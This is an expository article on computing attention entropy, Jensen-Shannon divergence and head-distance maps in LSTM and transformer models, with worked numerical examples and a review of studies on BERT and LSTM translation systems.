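# Measuring attention maps in transformers and LSTMs: entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence and head similarity

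## Attention weights in LSTMs and in transformers

Attention is a component of neural networks that process sequences such as sentences. At a given step, it assigns each position in the sequence an attention weight, with the weights summing to one, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The table of weights for one input is called an attention map. Because a map gives one number per position, it is easy to draw as shading over the words of a sentence and tempting to read as a record of which words mattered. Researchers also summarize maps with single numbers, chiefly entropy, which measures how spread out the weights are, and Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of weights differ.

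How much we can learn from such a figure depends on the network it comes from. Most of the evidence comes from two families, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and transformers. LSTMs process a sentence one step at a time, and researchers added attention to them as an extra layer. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, use attention in every layer.

### A weighted average on a short sentence

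A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a vector called its embedding. From the embeddings, the network computes further vectors called hidden states, one per position. In an example with invented figures, a network gives each position in the sentence "the film was dull" a score and a vector of two numbers.

| Token | Score | Weight | Vector |
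|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.04 | (1, 0) |
| film | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 2) |
| was | 0 | 0.04 | (1, 1) |
| dull | 3 | 0.81 | (−3, 1) |

The weights come from the scores by the softmax function, which takes the exponential of every score and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

Here the exponentials are 1, 2.72, 1 and 20.09, which add up to about 24.8. Softmax turns any list of finite scores into positive weights that sum to one, so every position gets some weight, however small. Multiplying each vector by its weight and adding the results gives (−2.35, 1.07), which is close to the vector for "dull". The next stage of the network receives only this weighted average from the calculation. If the vector at "dull" had been (0, 0), its weight would still have been 0.81, but it would have added nothing to the average.

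### Attention over a bidirectional LSTM

An LSTM carries a memory vector $m_t$ from one token to the next. At each position it combines the current embedding $x_t$ with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. In the notation of Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, apart from the letter for the memory, one step is:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

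$$\hat m_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c), \quad m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot \hat m_t, \quad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new information is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory goes into the hidden state.

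Gate values can be confused with attention weights because both are fractions, but each gate has one fraction for every entry of the memory vector, and these fractions need not sum to one over the sentence. An LSTM without an attention layer has no attention map. In the simplest translation systems of 2014, the encoder, which processes the source sentence, passed on only its last hidden state, so any information from the first word had to survive every later update.

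Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this single vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. They kept the hidden states of all positions and let the network compute a new average of them for each word of the translation. Their network used a gated unit similar to the LSTM, and they noted that LSTM units could be used instead. Later researchers used the same layer in classifiers, such as those that label a film review as positive or negative. The classifier that Jain and Wallace (2019) studied in *Attention is not Explanation* works as follows.

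1. One LSTM runs over the embeddings from left to right and a second from right to left. Joining their two hidden states at position $i$ gives the encoder state $h_i$.
2. A small network with learned parameters $W$, $b$ and $v$ scores each state: $e_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i + b)$.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$.
4. The weighted sum of the states is the context vector, $c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$.
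5. An output layer multiplies $c$ by another set of learned parameters and converts the result into the probability of each label.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) gives the scoring formula in step 2 for a classifier with a single text. The name "additive attention" comes from the fuller version, $v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q + b)$, which includes a query $q$, a vector that represents the information being sought. The state and the query pass through separate matrices before the network adds them. When the task is to answer a question about a passage, $q$ can be the last hidden state of an LSTM that has processed the question. A single text doesn't supply a query, and Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that designers either train a fixed vector for $q$ or drop the term. Such a classifier therefore applies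 the same scoring rule to every input.

It also has only one distribution of weights per input. A review of 179 tokens, the average length in the film-review corpus that Jain and Wallace used, gives a single row of 179 numbers. A translation model gives a full table, because the state of its decoder, the half that produces the translation, is used as a new query before each output word. Bahdanau and colleagues drew these tables and found plausible alignments in them. When their model translated "European Economic Area" into French, where the noun comes first, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", then moved back one word at a time for the two adjectives. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weight for the article was spread over both English words, which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it.

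### Self-attention, heads and layers

In 2017, recurrent networks, especially LSTMs, were still the established choice for translation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and built the transformer, a network in which only attention carries information between positions. Its main operation is self-attention, where each position in a sequence takes a weighted average over positions in the same sequence.

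Every position supplies three vectors, which the network obtains by multiplying the current hidden state by three learned matrices. The query of position $i$ and the key of position $j$ together determine a score, and the value vector of position $j$ is what enters the average:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

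Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. If those entries were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key with 64 entries each would have a standard deviation of 8. Scores of that size push softmax towards giving one position nearly all the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes the gradients extremely small. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counters this. The scaling also affects every later measurement of entropy, because the size of the scores controls how concentrated the weights are.

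In the running example there are now four rows, one for each of "the", "film", "was" and "dull", and each row sums to one. Researchers say a position attends to the positions where its row has weight. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before softmax, which makes those weights exactly zero. The row for "film" then divides its weight between "the" and "film". The row for "the", the first word, has a weight of one on "the" in every head, regardless of how the model was trained.

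A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. Each calculation is called a head and has its own map. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 entries. It joined the eight outputs into a vector of 512 entries and multiplied that by one more learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single average blurs together information that a position may need from different places.

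After attention, each layer applies a small feed-forward network (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) to every position separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. Both kinds of layer add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream.

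The addition makes the transformer very different from the LSTM classifier. In the LSTM classifier, only the context vector reaches the output layer, so everything the classifier uses has to pass through one weighted average. In a transformer, a head's output is one of many contributions, and a position keeps what it already held even if a head adds nothing to it.

Many studies of attention maps use BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) describes the base version as having 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 maps for each input. An input of 128 tokens produces more than 2.3 million weights, compared with 128 for an LSTM classifier on the same text. That is too many to inspect by eye, so researchers use summary statistics.

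The rows and columns of these maps also don't always correspond to whole words. BERT's input includes a marker at the start and a separator after each text, and the model's vocabulary split about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data into pieces. To get a map between words, Clark and colleagues summed the weights that a word's pieces received and averaged the pieces' rows, which keeps each row's sum at one.

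### What stands at a position

An attention heat map displays each weight on a word, but the network applies that weight to a vector. In both LSTMs and transformers, the vector usually contains information about more than that word.

Bahdanau and colleagues chose a bidirectional encoder so that each state would summarise the words before and after it, mostly those nearby. In "the film was dull", the states at "film" and "dull" can therefore each contain information about the other word. A classifier could put 0.81 of its weight on the state at "film" and still base its prediction on "dull". *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) accordingly treats the weight as belonging to the word in its context. It adds that training a network only to classify does not encourage it to preserve the individual word in its state. Tutek and Šnajder tried several remedies, including adding each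 word's embedding back to its hidden state, much as a transformer's residual connections do by default.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states within a sentence are in trained one-layer LSTMs. They averaged the cosines between each state and the mean of all the states in its sentence, a measure called conicity. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On film reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. The more similar the states are, the less the attention weights matter, since any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector. But a cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the states are similar but not interchangeable. A direction common to all the states could also raise conicity without any exchange of content between words.

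Mohankumar and colleagues' breakdown of attention by token type is more suggestive. Punctuation received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp reviews, where it made up 11.0% of the tokens, and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, where it made up 10.5%. Punctuation itself carries little information about what is being reviewed, but the hidden state at a comma may hold a good summary of the clause before it. Mohankumar and colleagues offer this as one possible reason punctuation receives so much attention.

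In a transformer, unlike in an LSTM, the first layer's attention works on embeddings that each hold one token and its position, so a weight on "film" there is a weight on "film" alone. From the second layer on, each vector mixes information from several tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tracked this mixing in BERT on 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. For each hidden state, they calculated how strongly it would respond to a small change in each input embedding, and expressed each response as a share of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

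However, the same experiments also showed that hidden states retain information about their original tokens. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings and looked for the nearest match among the tokens of the same input. Even from the last layer, this recovered the right token 93% of the time. The test is lenient because it involves only a few dozen candidates, and a state can clearly identify its original token even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. So the word printed beside a row in layer 10 usually identifies the position correctly, but it describes only part of the vector's content.

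### Where weight goes, what moves, what caused the output

People use attention maps to answer three questions, which need different evidence. The first is where the weight goes, which the map records directly. Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence are calculated from the weights alone, so they describe only where the weight goes.

The information that moves also depends on the value vectors, so a token can receive a large weight and contribute little. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. Yet from layer 5 on, the gradient of the training loss with respect to those weights was very small, so slightly more or less attention to the separator would hardly have changed the predictions. They suspect that a head puts its weight there when it has no function to perform. An attention map alone can't distinguish this case from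 one in which the same weight on another token might have moved a lot of information.

Determining what caused the output is harder still, because the output also depends on everything before and after the attention layer. Jain and Wallace call an explanation faithful when it indicates why the model made its prediction. Bastings and Filippova object that attention weights reflect a single point in the computation, where each word's state may already contain information from other words. They recommend that developers who want to know which input words mattered use methods that follow the whole path from input to output, such as computing gradients or erasing a word to see whether the prediction changes. They still see a place for studying what attention does inside a model, which is a different goal. Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who wrote *Attention is not not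 Explanation*, about whether the weights can nonetheless serve as explanations. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

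## How entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence and head distances are calculated

Suppose that three heads of a transformer process "the film was dull", and that each produces a row of attention weights for the token "film". Head A puts 0.7 of its weight on "the", head B puts 0.7 on "dull", and head C spreads its weight evenly:

$$A = (0.7,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1), \qquad B = (0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.7), \qquad C = (0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$$

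These invented rows are enough to work through entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and the maps that researchers draw from them.

### Entropy of one row

The Shannon entropy of a row $p$ over $n$ positions is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one position has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when the weight is even.

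For head A, the weight of 0.7 contributes 0.250 and each of the three weights of 0.1 contributes 0.230, so the entropy is 0.940 nats. Almost three quarters of this comes from the three tokens with little weight. Head B has the same four weights in a different order, so its entropy is also 0.940, although its largest weight is on a different word. Head C has the maximum entropy for four tokens, $\ln 4 = 1.386$.

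The effective number of attended positions, $\exp(H)$, is easier to picture than entropy in nats. It is the number of positions over which evenly spread attention would have the same entropy. This number is 2.56 for A and B, and 4 for C. Normalised entropy, $H/\ln n$, divides the entropy by its maximum, giving 0.678 for A and B, and 1 for C.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, also measured concentration by counting how many of the largest weights must be added to reach a given share of the total. At their thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the counts are one, one and three for head A and two, three and four for head C. These counts are easier to interpret than entropy, but they depend on the threshold.

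### Rényi and top-k entropy

Rényi entropy has a parameter $\alpha$, called the order, that controls how much the large weights count:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. At order 2, Rényi entropy is $-\ln \sum_i p_i^2$. The squares of A's weights add up to 0.52, so its order-2 entropy is 0.654 and its effective number of positions is $1/0.52 = 1.92$, compared with 2.56 using Shannon entropy. An even row has the same entropy at every order.

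Order 2 has a direct connection to softmax, as Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, point out. If the score of position $i$ rises slightly, its own weight rises at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$. Adding these rates over all positions gives the trace of the softmax Jacobian, the table of derivatives of weights with respect to scores:

$$\operatorname{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - \exp(-H_2)$$

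The trace is 0.48 for head A, 0.75 for head C and 0 for a row with all its weight on one token, so a small change in the scores moves concentrated weights less. The trace levels off quickly as attention spreads: it is 0.99 for an even row over 100 positions and 0.999 for one over 1,000. It describes only how the weights respond to the scores, and the scores in turn depend on the model's parameters.

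Top-k entropy is the Shannon entropy of the $k$ largest weights after they are rescaled to sum to one. With $k = 2$, head A's weights become 0.875 and 0.125, and its entropy falls to 0.377.

These definitions can rank the same two heads in opposite orders. For example, one head might put 0.7 of its weight on a single token and divide the remaining 0.3 evenly among 100 others, while a second head attends evenly to four tokens.

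| Measure | 0.7 on one token, 0.3 over 100 others | Even over four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1.99 | 1.39 |
| Rényi entropy, order 2 | 0.71 | 1.39 |
| Top-4 entropy | 0.08 | 1.39 |

The first head is broader than the second by Shannon entropy but narrower by the other measures. Softmax gives every visible position some weight, so long texts tend to produce tails like this one. Readers therefore need to know which kind of entropy a paper used before they can compare its "attention entropy" values with another paper's.

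### Jensen-Shannon divergence between two rows

Averaging heads A and B position by position gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), a row with an entropy of 1.194. That is more than the 0.940 of either head, because the heads favour different tokens. JSD is the difference between the entropy of the average row, or mixture, and the average entropy of the two rows:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

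So JSD(A, B) is 1.194 − 0.940, which gives 0.253 when calculated from the unrounded values. The average of A and C is (0.475, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175), with an entropy of 1.269. The entropies of A and C average 1.163, so JSD(A, C) is 0.105, again from the unrounded values. JSD(B, C) is the same by symmetry.

The range of the JSD can be explained with a game in which a fair coin toss selects head A or head B, and a token is then drawn at random with the probabilities in that head's row. The JSD is the average amount of information that the token gives about the result of the toss. If the rows are identical, the token gives no information and the JSD is zero. If the rows have no tokens in common, the token always identifies the head, and the JSD reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, whatever the length of the sentence. With base-2 logarithms, as in *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016), a paper on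 searching collections by distance, the JSD ranges from 0 to 1, and JSD(A, B) is 0.365 bits.

JSD also has a form based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, use this form to compare heads:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

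The Kullback-Leibler divergence alone would be awkward for comparing attention rows because it depends on the direction (0.446 from A to C, but 0.430 from C to A) and is infinite if $Q$ has a zero where $P$ has some weight. JSD stays finite because the mixture $M$ has weight wherever either row does. Lin (1991) presented this as an advantage of the new measures in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*. A finite value matters for attention when rounding or a deliberate edit leaves some weights at exactly zero.

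JSD is symmetric, but it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense because it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. The JSD from A to B is 0.253, while the two steps through C add up to only 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.211. The square roots satisfy the rule, with 0.503 for the direct route and 0.324 + 0.324 = 0.649 through C.

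Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a measure closely related to Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) that satisfies the triangle inequality. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that the square root of JSD always satisfies this inequality, and that JSD itself is not a metric for any set of at least two positions. infomeasure's documentation page *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)* calls the square root the "Jensen-Shannon distance", while Clark and colleagues use that name for sums of the divergence.

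### From rows to a table of head distances

One token says little about how similar two heads are. Clark and colleagues therefore add up the JSD between the two heads' rows over every token in a corpus:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{t} \mathrm{JSD}\big(H_i(t),\, H_j(t)\big)$$

Here $H_i(t)$ is the row that head $i$ produces for token $t$. If the corpus consisted only of the token "film" in the example, the table would be:

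| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.253 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.253 | 0 | 0.105 |
| C | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 |

Adding a second token for which all three heads had identical rows would leave the sums unchanged and halve the averages. For a fixed corpus, using averages instead of sums only rescales the table. Averages are easier to read because they stay between 0 and 0.693.

BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. With 1,000 segments of up to 128 tokens, each pair's entry combines up to 128,000 divergences. Very different patterns can produce the same entry. For example, two heads have an average divergence of 0.069 whether they diverge by 0.069 on every token or have no overlap on a tenth of the tokens and agree exactly on the rest. A histogram of the pair's divergences would distinguish these cases.

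### Drawing the table on a plane

Nobody can take in 10,296 distances at once. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) gives each head a point on a plane, with the distances between points as close as possible to those in the table. A common measure of the mismatch is called stress:

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert - \delta_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the point for head $i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the table's entry for heads $i$ and $j$. A stress of zero means that the distances between points on the map match the table exactly.

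1. Place all the points at random.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of points and compare it with the table.
3. Move points closer together where the map distance is too long, and further apart where it is too short, so that the stress falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the stress hardly changes.

The stress depends only on distances, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the map doesn't change it. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no meaning of their own. If early layers are on the left and late layers on the right, the separation may be informative, even though its direction is arbitrary.

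The three example heads show a problem with using JSD itself as the distance. No triangle has sides of 0.253, 0.105 and 0.105, because the two short sides add up to less than the long one. The best MDS fit puts the heads on a straight line with C in the middle, which makes the distance from A to B 0.239 and the other two 0.119. Every distance is off by 0.014, and the stress is 0.084. With the square roots, the sides are 0.503, 0.324 and 0.324, which do form a triangle, so MDS can reproduce them with no stress.

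Nonetheless, Clark and colleagues feed the summed JSD into MDS, not its square root. Briët and Harremoës (2008) prove in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that distributions can be represented as points in a Hilbert space, a generalisation of ordinary space that may have infinitely many dimensions, so that JSD is the squared distance between two points. Squared distances over separate tokens add up to another squared distance, as in Pythagoras's theorem, so the summed JSD is a squared distance and its square root is an exact distance.

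Squaring makes long distances longer relative to short ones. In the example, B is 2.40 times as far from A as C is by JSD, but only 1.55 times as far by its square root. A map of summed JSD can therefore exaggerate the gaps between groups of heads. Taking the root of the sum wouldn't change which of two pairs is closer in the table, so a finding that a head's nearest neighbours are in its own layer would still hold. However, taking the root for each token before adding can change which pair is closer.

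The effect on the map also depends on the version of MDS. Clark and colleagues describe matching the distances themselves as closely as possible, which is metric MDS. But for the method they cite Kruskal's 1964 paper on nonmetric MDS, which fits only the order of the distances. Taking the square root of every entry preserves that order, so it doesn't change the nonmetric fit.

Even true distances can't always be reproduced in a plane. Suppose one more head puts 0.7 of its weight on "film", another puts 0.7 on "was", and both put 0.1 on each other token. Together with A and B, they make four heads, each 0.503 from the others by root JSD. Four points at equal distances form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which needs three dimensions. *Hilbert Exclusion* shows that any four distributions fit exactly into three dimensions under this distance. Head C is 0.324 from each of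 the four heads. In three dimensions, the only point equally far from all four corners is the centre of the tetrahedron, which is 0.308 from them, so adding C requires a fourth dimension. A set of 144 heads could need as many as 143 dimensions.

On a plane, the four equidistant heads can form a square with sides of 0.429 and diagonals of 0.607. The stress is then 0.169, and two of the pairs look 41% further apart than the other four, although all six distances are equal in the table. The random start determines which heads end up at opposite corners. A triangle with the fourth head at its centre has a higher stress, 0.259, but at the right size no small movement immediately reduces the stress, so a procedure that started in exactly that arrangement would stay there.

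For this reason, a reader should ask for the stress value of any published head map and for the results from other random starts. Clark and colleagues published their map without a stress value. Stress tends to rise with the number of points, so it helps to compare the value with the stress of a map made from the same distances shuffled among the pairs of heads. If two heads look close on the map and it matters whether they are, the safest check is their distance in the original table.

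### Averaging before or after taking entropy

Suppose a head puts all its weight on "film" in one row and all of it on "dull" in another. Each row has zero entropy, so the average entropy is zero. Averaging the rows before taking the entropy gives a weight of 0.5 on each token and an entropy of 0.693, so the head appears spread over two tokens even though each row is concentrated on one.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They calculated the entropy of each attention map row for each sample, then averaged the entropies. They warn that averaging the attention maps over samples first systematically overestimates the entropy, because entropy is concave and so the entropy of an average can't be less than the average of the entropies.

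Li and colleagues average first by design, though over heads instead of samples. For each token that a language model generates, they average the rows of all the heads in one layer and take the entropy of the result. This gives one value per token and layer, but it combines the spread within each head with the disagreement between heads. The two parts can be separated exactly by extending JSD to $m$ heads:

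$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\frac1m\sum_{h=1}^{m} P_h\right)}_{\text{entropy of averaged attention}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{h=1}^{m} H(P_h)}_{\text{mean entropy per head}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{JSD}(P_1,\dots,P_m)}_{\text{disagreement among heads}}$$

This equation is the definition of JSD among several distributions, rearranged. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a page in the documentation for the dit software library, derives the measure the same way, as the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality for entropy. *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index* (Nielsen, 2021) traces the version for many distributions to an "information radius" that Sibson proposed in 1969. The maximum JSD among $m$ heads is $\ln m$, so it can exceed $\ln 2$ when there are more than two heads.

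The average of heads A, B and C is (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35), with an entropy of 1.304. The mean entropy per head is 1.089 and the JSD among the three is 0.215. The averaged attention has 94% of the maximum entropy, even though two of the three heads put most of their weight on a single token.

In the extreme case, four heads each put all their weight on a different one of four tokens. Their averaged attention has an entropy of $\ln 4$, the same as if every head spread its weight evenly over the four tokens. Li and colleagues interpret high entropy as broad use of the context, which is a fair description of the layer as a whole, but their measure can't show whether the individual heads attend broadly. Reporting the mean entropy per head as well would show this.

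The same equation applies to averages over inputs, where the JSD term measures how much a head's row changes from one input to the next. This is useful to know, and the term is an error only when someone reports the entropy of an averaged map as the concentration of a typical row.

The order of operations also matters for the transformed measures. If one row has an effective number of 1 and another has 4, their average effective number is 2.5, but the exponential of their average entropy is 2. Ostmeier and colleagues convert each row's Rényi entropy to a trace before averaging over tokens. Converting the average entropy instead would generally give a different value.

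### Sequence length and causal masks

The maximum entropy of a row grows with the number of positions, so raw values from texts of different lengths are hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues had this problem with two datasets, one with 4 positions per row and the other with 35. The maximum entropy was about 2.6 times as high for the longer rows, so they divided each row's entropy by the logarithm of its number of positions.

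Normalising suits heads whose attention spreads out in proportion to the text, but it can mislead for heads that use a fixed number of tokens. A head that always attends evenly to four tokens has a normalised entropy of 1 in a text of four tokens and 0.29 in one of 128. It appears to become more selective as the text grows, but its effective number of positions, $\exp(H)$, stays at 4. Both figures are correct, because normalised entropy measures the spread relative to the number of tokens available, while $\exp(H)$ measures it as a count.

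In a model with a causal mask, the number of visible positions differs from row to row, so each row needs its own maximum entropy. Li and colleagues divide the entropy at token $t$ by $\ln N_t$, where $N_t$ is the number of positions visible to it. If a causal head spreads its weight evenly over every visible position in a text of 128 tokens, its average entropy is 3.88 nats. Dividing that by $\ln 128$ gives 0.80, even though no row could be more spread out, while dividing each row by its own maximum gives 1. The first token's row has to be left out because it has only one visible position, which makes both its entropy and its maximum zero.

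Li and colleagues also tested a version that keeps only the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights. This fixes the maximum entropy at $\ln 256$ for every later token, but late in a long answer it discards all the recent positions. Across their definitions, low-entropy tokens consistently needed fewer positions than high-entropy tokens to collect the same share of attention. The distance to those positions depended more on the definition, so their evidence better supports a claim about how concentrated attention is than one about whether it is local or distant.

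### Merged words and dropped tokens

Merging word pieces by the rule of Clark and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues also follow, changes entropy in two ways. Summing the weights on a word's pieces lowers a row's entropy whenever more than one piece has nonzero weight. If the two pieces of a word receive 0.4 each and another word receives 0.2, the entropy is 1.055 before the merge and 0.500 after it. Averaging the pieces' rows can then raise the entropy, for the reason given above. The net effect depends on the head. Neither step can increase the JSD between two heads, so the distance between them computed on words is never larger than the sum computed on tokens, provided that sum gives each word the same total weight.

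Dropping special tokens can have a much larger effect. A row with 0.9 of its weight on a separator and 0.01 on each of ten words has an entropy of 0.555, or 23% of the maximum for 11 positions. Without the separator, the weights rescale to 0.1 on each word, which gives the highest possible entropy for ten positions. Distances between heads are just as sensitive. If two heads both put 0.9 on the separator and the remaining 0.1 on different words, their JSD is 0.069 with the separator and 0.693 without it.

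Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's start marker and separators when they tested which word each head attended to most, and found that this changed accuracy little for most heads. This doesn't show that entropy or JSD would also change little, because both depend on every weight in the row, while the test depends only on the largest weight on another word. Leaving a token out of the calculation also doesn't remove it from the model, where its weight may serve a purpose.

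### Cosine, correlation and Frobenius distance

JSD is one of several ways to compare attention maps. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two rows, ignoring their lengths as vectors. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each row's mean. The Frobenius distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries of two maps. For a single row, it equals the Euclidean distance.

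| Pair | JSD | Root JSD | Cosine | Correlation | Frobenius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.253 | 0.503 | 0.31 | −0.33 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.105 | 0.324 | 0.69 | undefined | 0.52 |
| B and C | 0.105 | 0.324 | 0.69 | undefined | 0.52 |

Correlation is undefined for head C because its weights are all equal and so have zero variance. Frobenius distance is small between two broad heads even if they attend to entirely different tokens. Two rows with all their weight on different tokens are 1.41 apart, while two rows that spread their weight evenly over separate sets of 50 tokens are only 0.2 apart. In both cases, JSD is 0.693 and cosine similarity is zero. None of these measures accounts for the distance between positions, so shifting weight to the next word counts the same as shifting it across the sentence.

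Wu and colleagues used Frobenius distance, correlation and JSD to compare entire layers. For each head in the first layer, they found the most similar head in the second, then averaged these best matches. Several heads can share the same best match, so the layers can score as similar even if some heads in the second layer have no counterpart in the first. The score can also change if the matching starts from the second layer instead.

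All of these methods need two maps of the same text, split into the same tokens. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* avoids this requirement by calculating a list of features for each map and reducing the list with principal component analysis. Each head then has its own cloud of points, and the method measures distances between these clouds. It can therefore place heads from several language models in the same space, but the distances depend on the choice of features.

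## Entropy by head and layer in trained models

Researchers can measure attention entropy without changing the model. They run the trained model on ordinary text, record the attention weights, and average the entropies by head, layer or type of word. The first studies of this kind examined LSTM translation systems.

### Nouns and verbs in LSTM translation

In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) asked whether attention does the same job as word alignment, which links each word of a translation to the source words it translates. They trained two German-to-English LSTM systems on 4.2 million sentence pairs and compared the attention weights with manual alignments of 508 sentences. Their detailed results come from the better system, which feeds the result of each attention step into the next.

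Attention was among the most concentrated when the system produced nouns, and it was more spread out for verbs. The number of aligned source words doesn't explain this difference, because it averages 1.1 for nouns and 1.2 for verbs. For nouns, 68% of the attention went to the aligned words, compared with 49% for verbs. Of the remaining attention for verbs, 16% went to adverbs, 14% to punctuation, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, objects and subjects.

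The translation system spread its attention more broadly for verbs than for nouns, yet it predicted verbs better on average. For verbs, entropy also had only a low correlation with prediction loss. These results suggest that broad attention was not a sign of confusion. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb correctly requires attention to several parts of the sentence.

Pronouns and particles (words such as "off" and "up") also had broad attention. Ghader and Monz considered whether the model fails to pick out the relevant places or draws on several of them at once. They favoured the second explanation because the prediction losses were relatively low. However, the decoder also had the preceding words of the reference translation, and a particle such as "up" may be easy to predict after "gave" whatever the attention does. Low loss therefore doesn't show whether the broad attention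 helped the prediction or hardly affected it.

### Broad heads in the first layers of BERT and GPT-2

In a transformer, entropy can also differ between heads that process the same token. Clark and colleagues measured this in BERT-base, using 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Each segment contained two consecutive paragraphs, with BERT's usual start marker and separators. Unlike in BERT's training, they did not mask any words. They averaged the entropy of each head's rows to get one value for each of the 144 heads.

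Some heads, especially in the lower layers, had very broad attention, typically putting at most 10% of their weight on any single word. A row with no weight above 0.1 has an entropy of at least $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and the maximum for 128 tokens is 4.85 nats. The output of such a head is roughly an average over the whole segment.

Narrow heads occur in the same layers as broad ones. Clark and colleagues found five heads (in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6) that put more than half of their attention weight on the next token, and four (in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8) that put more than half on the previous token. A layer's average entropy can therefore fall between the values for its broad and narrow heads without being typical of either group.

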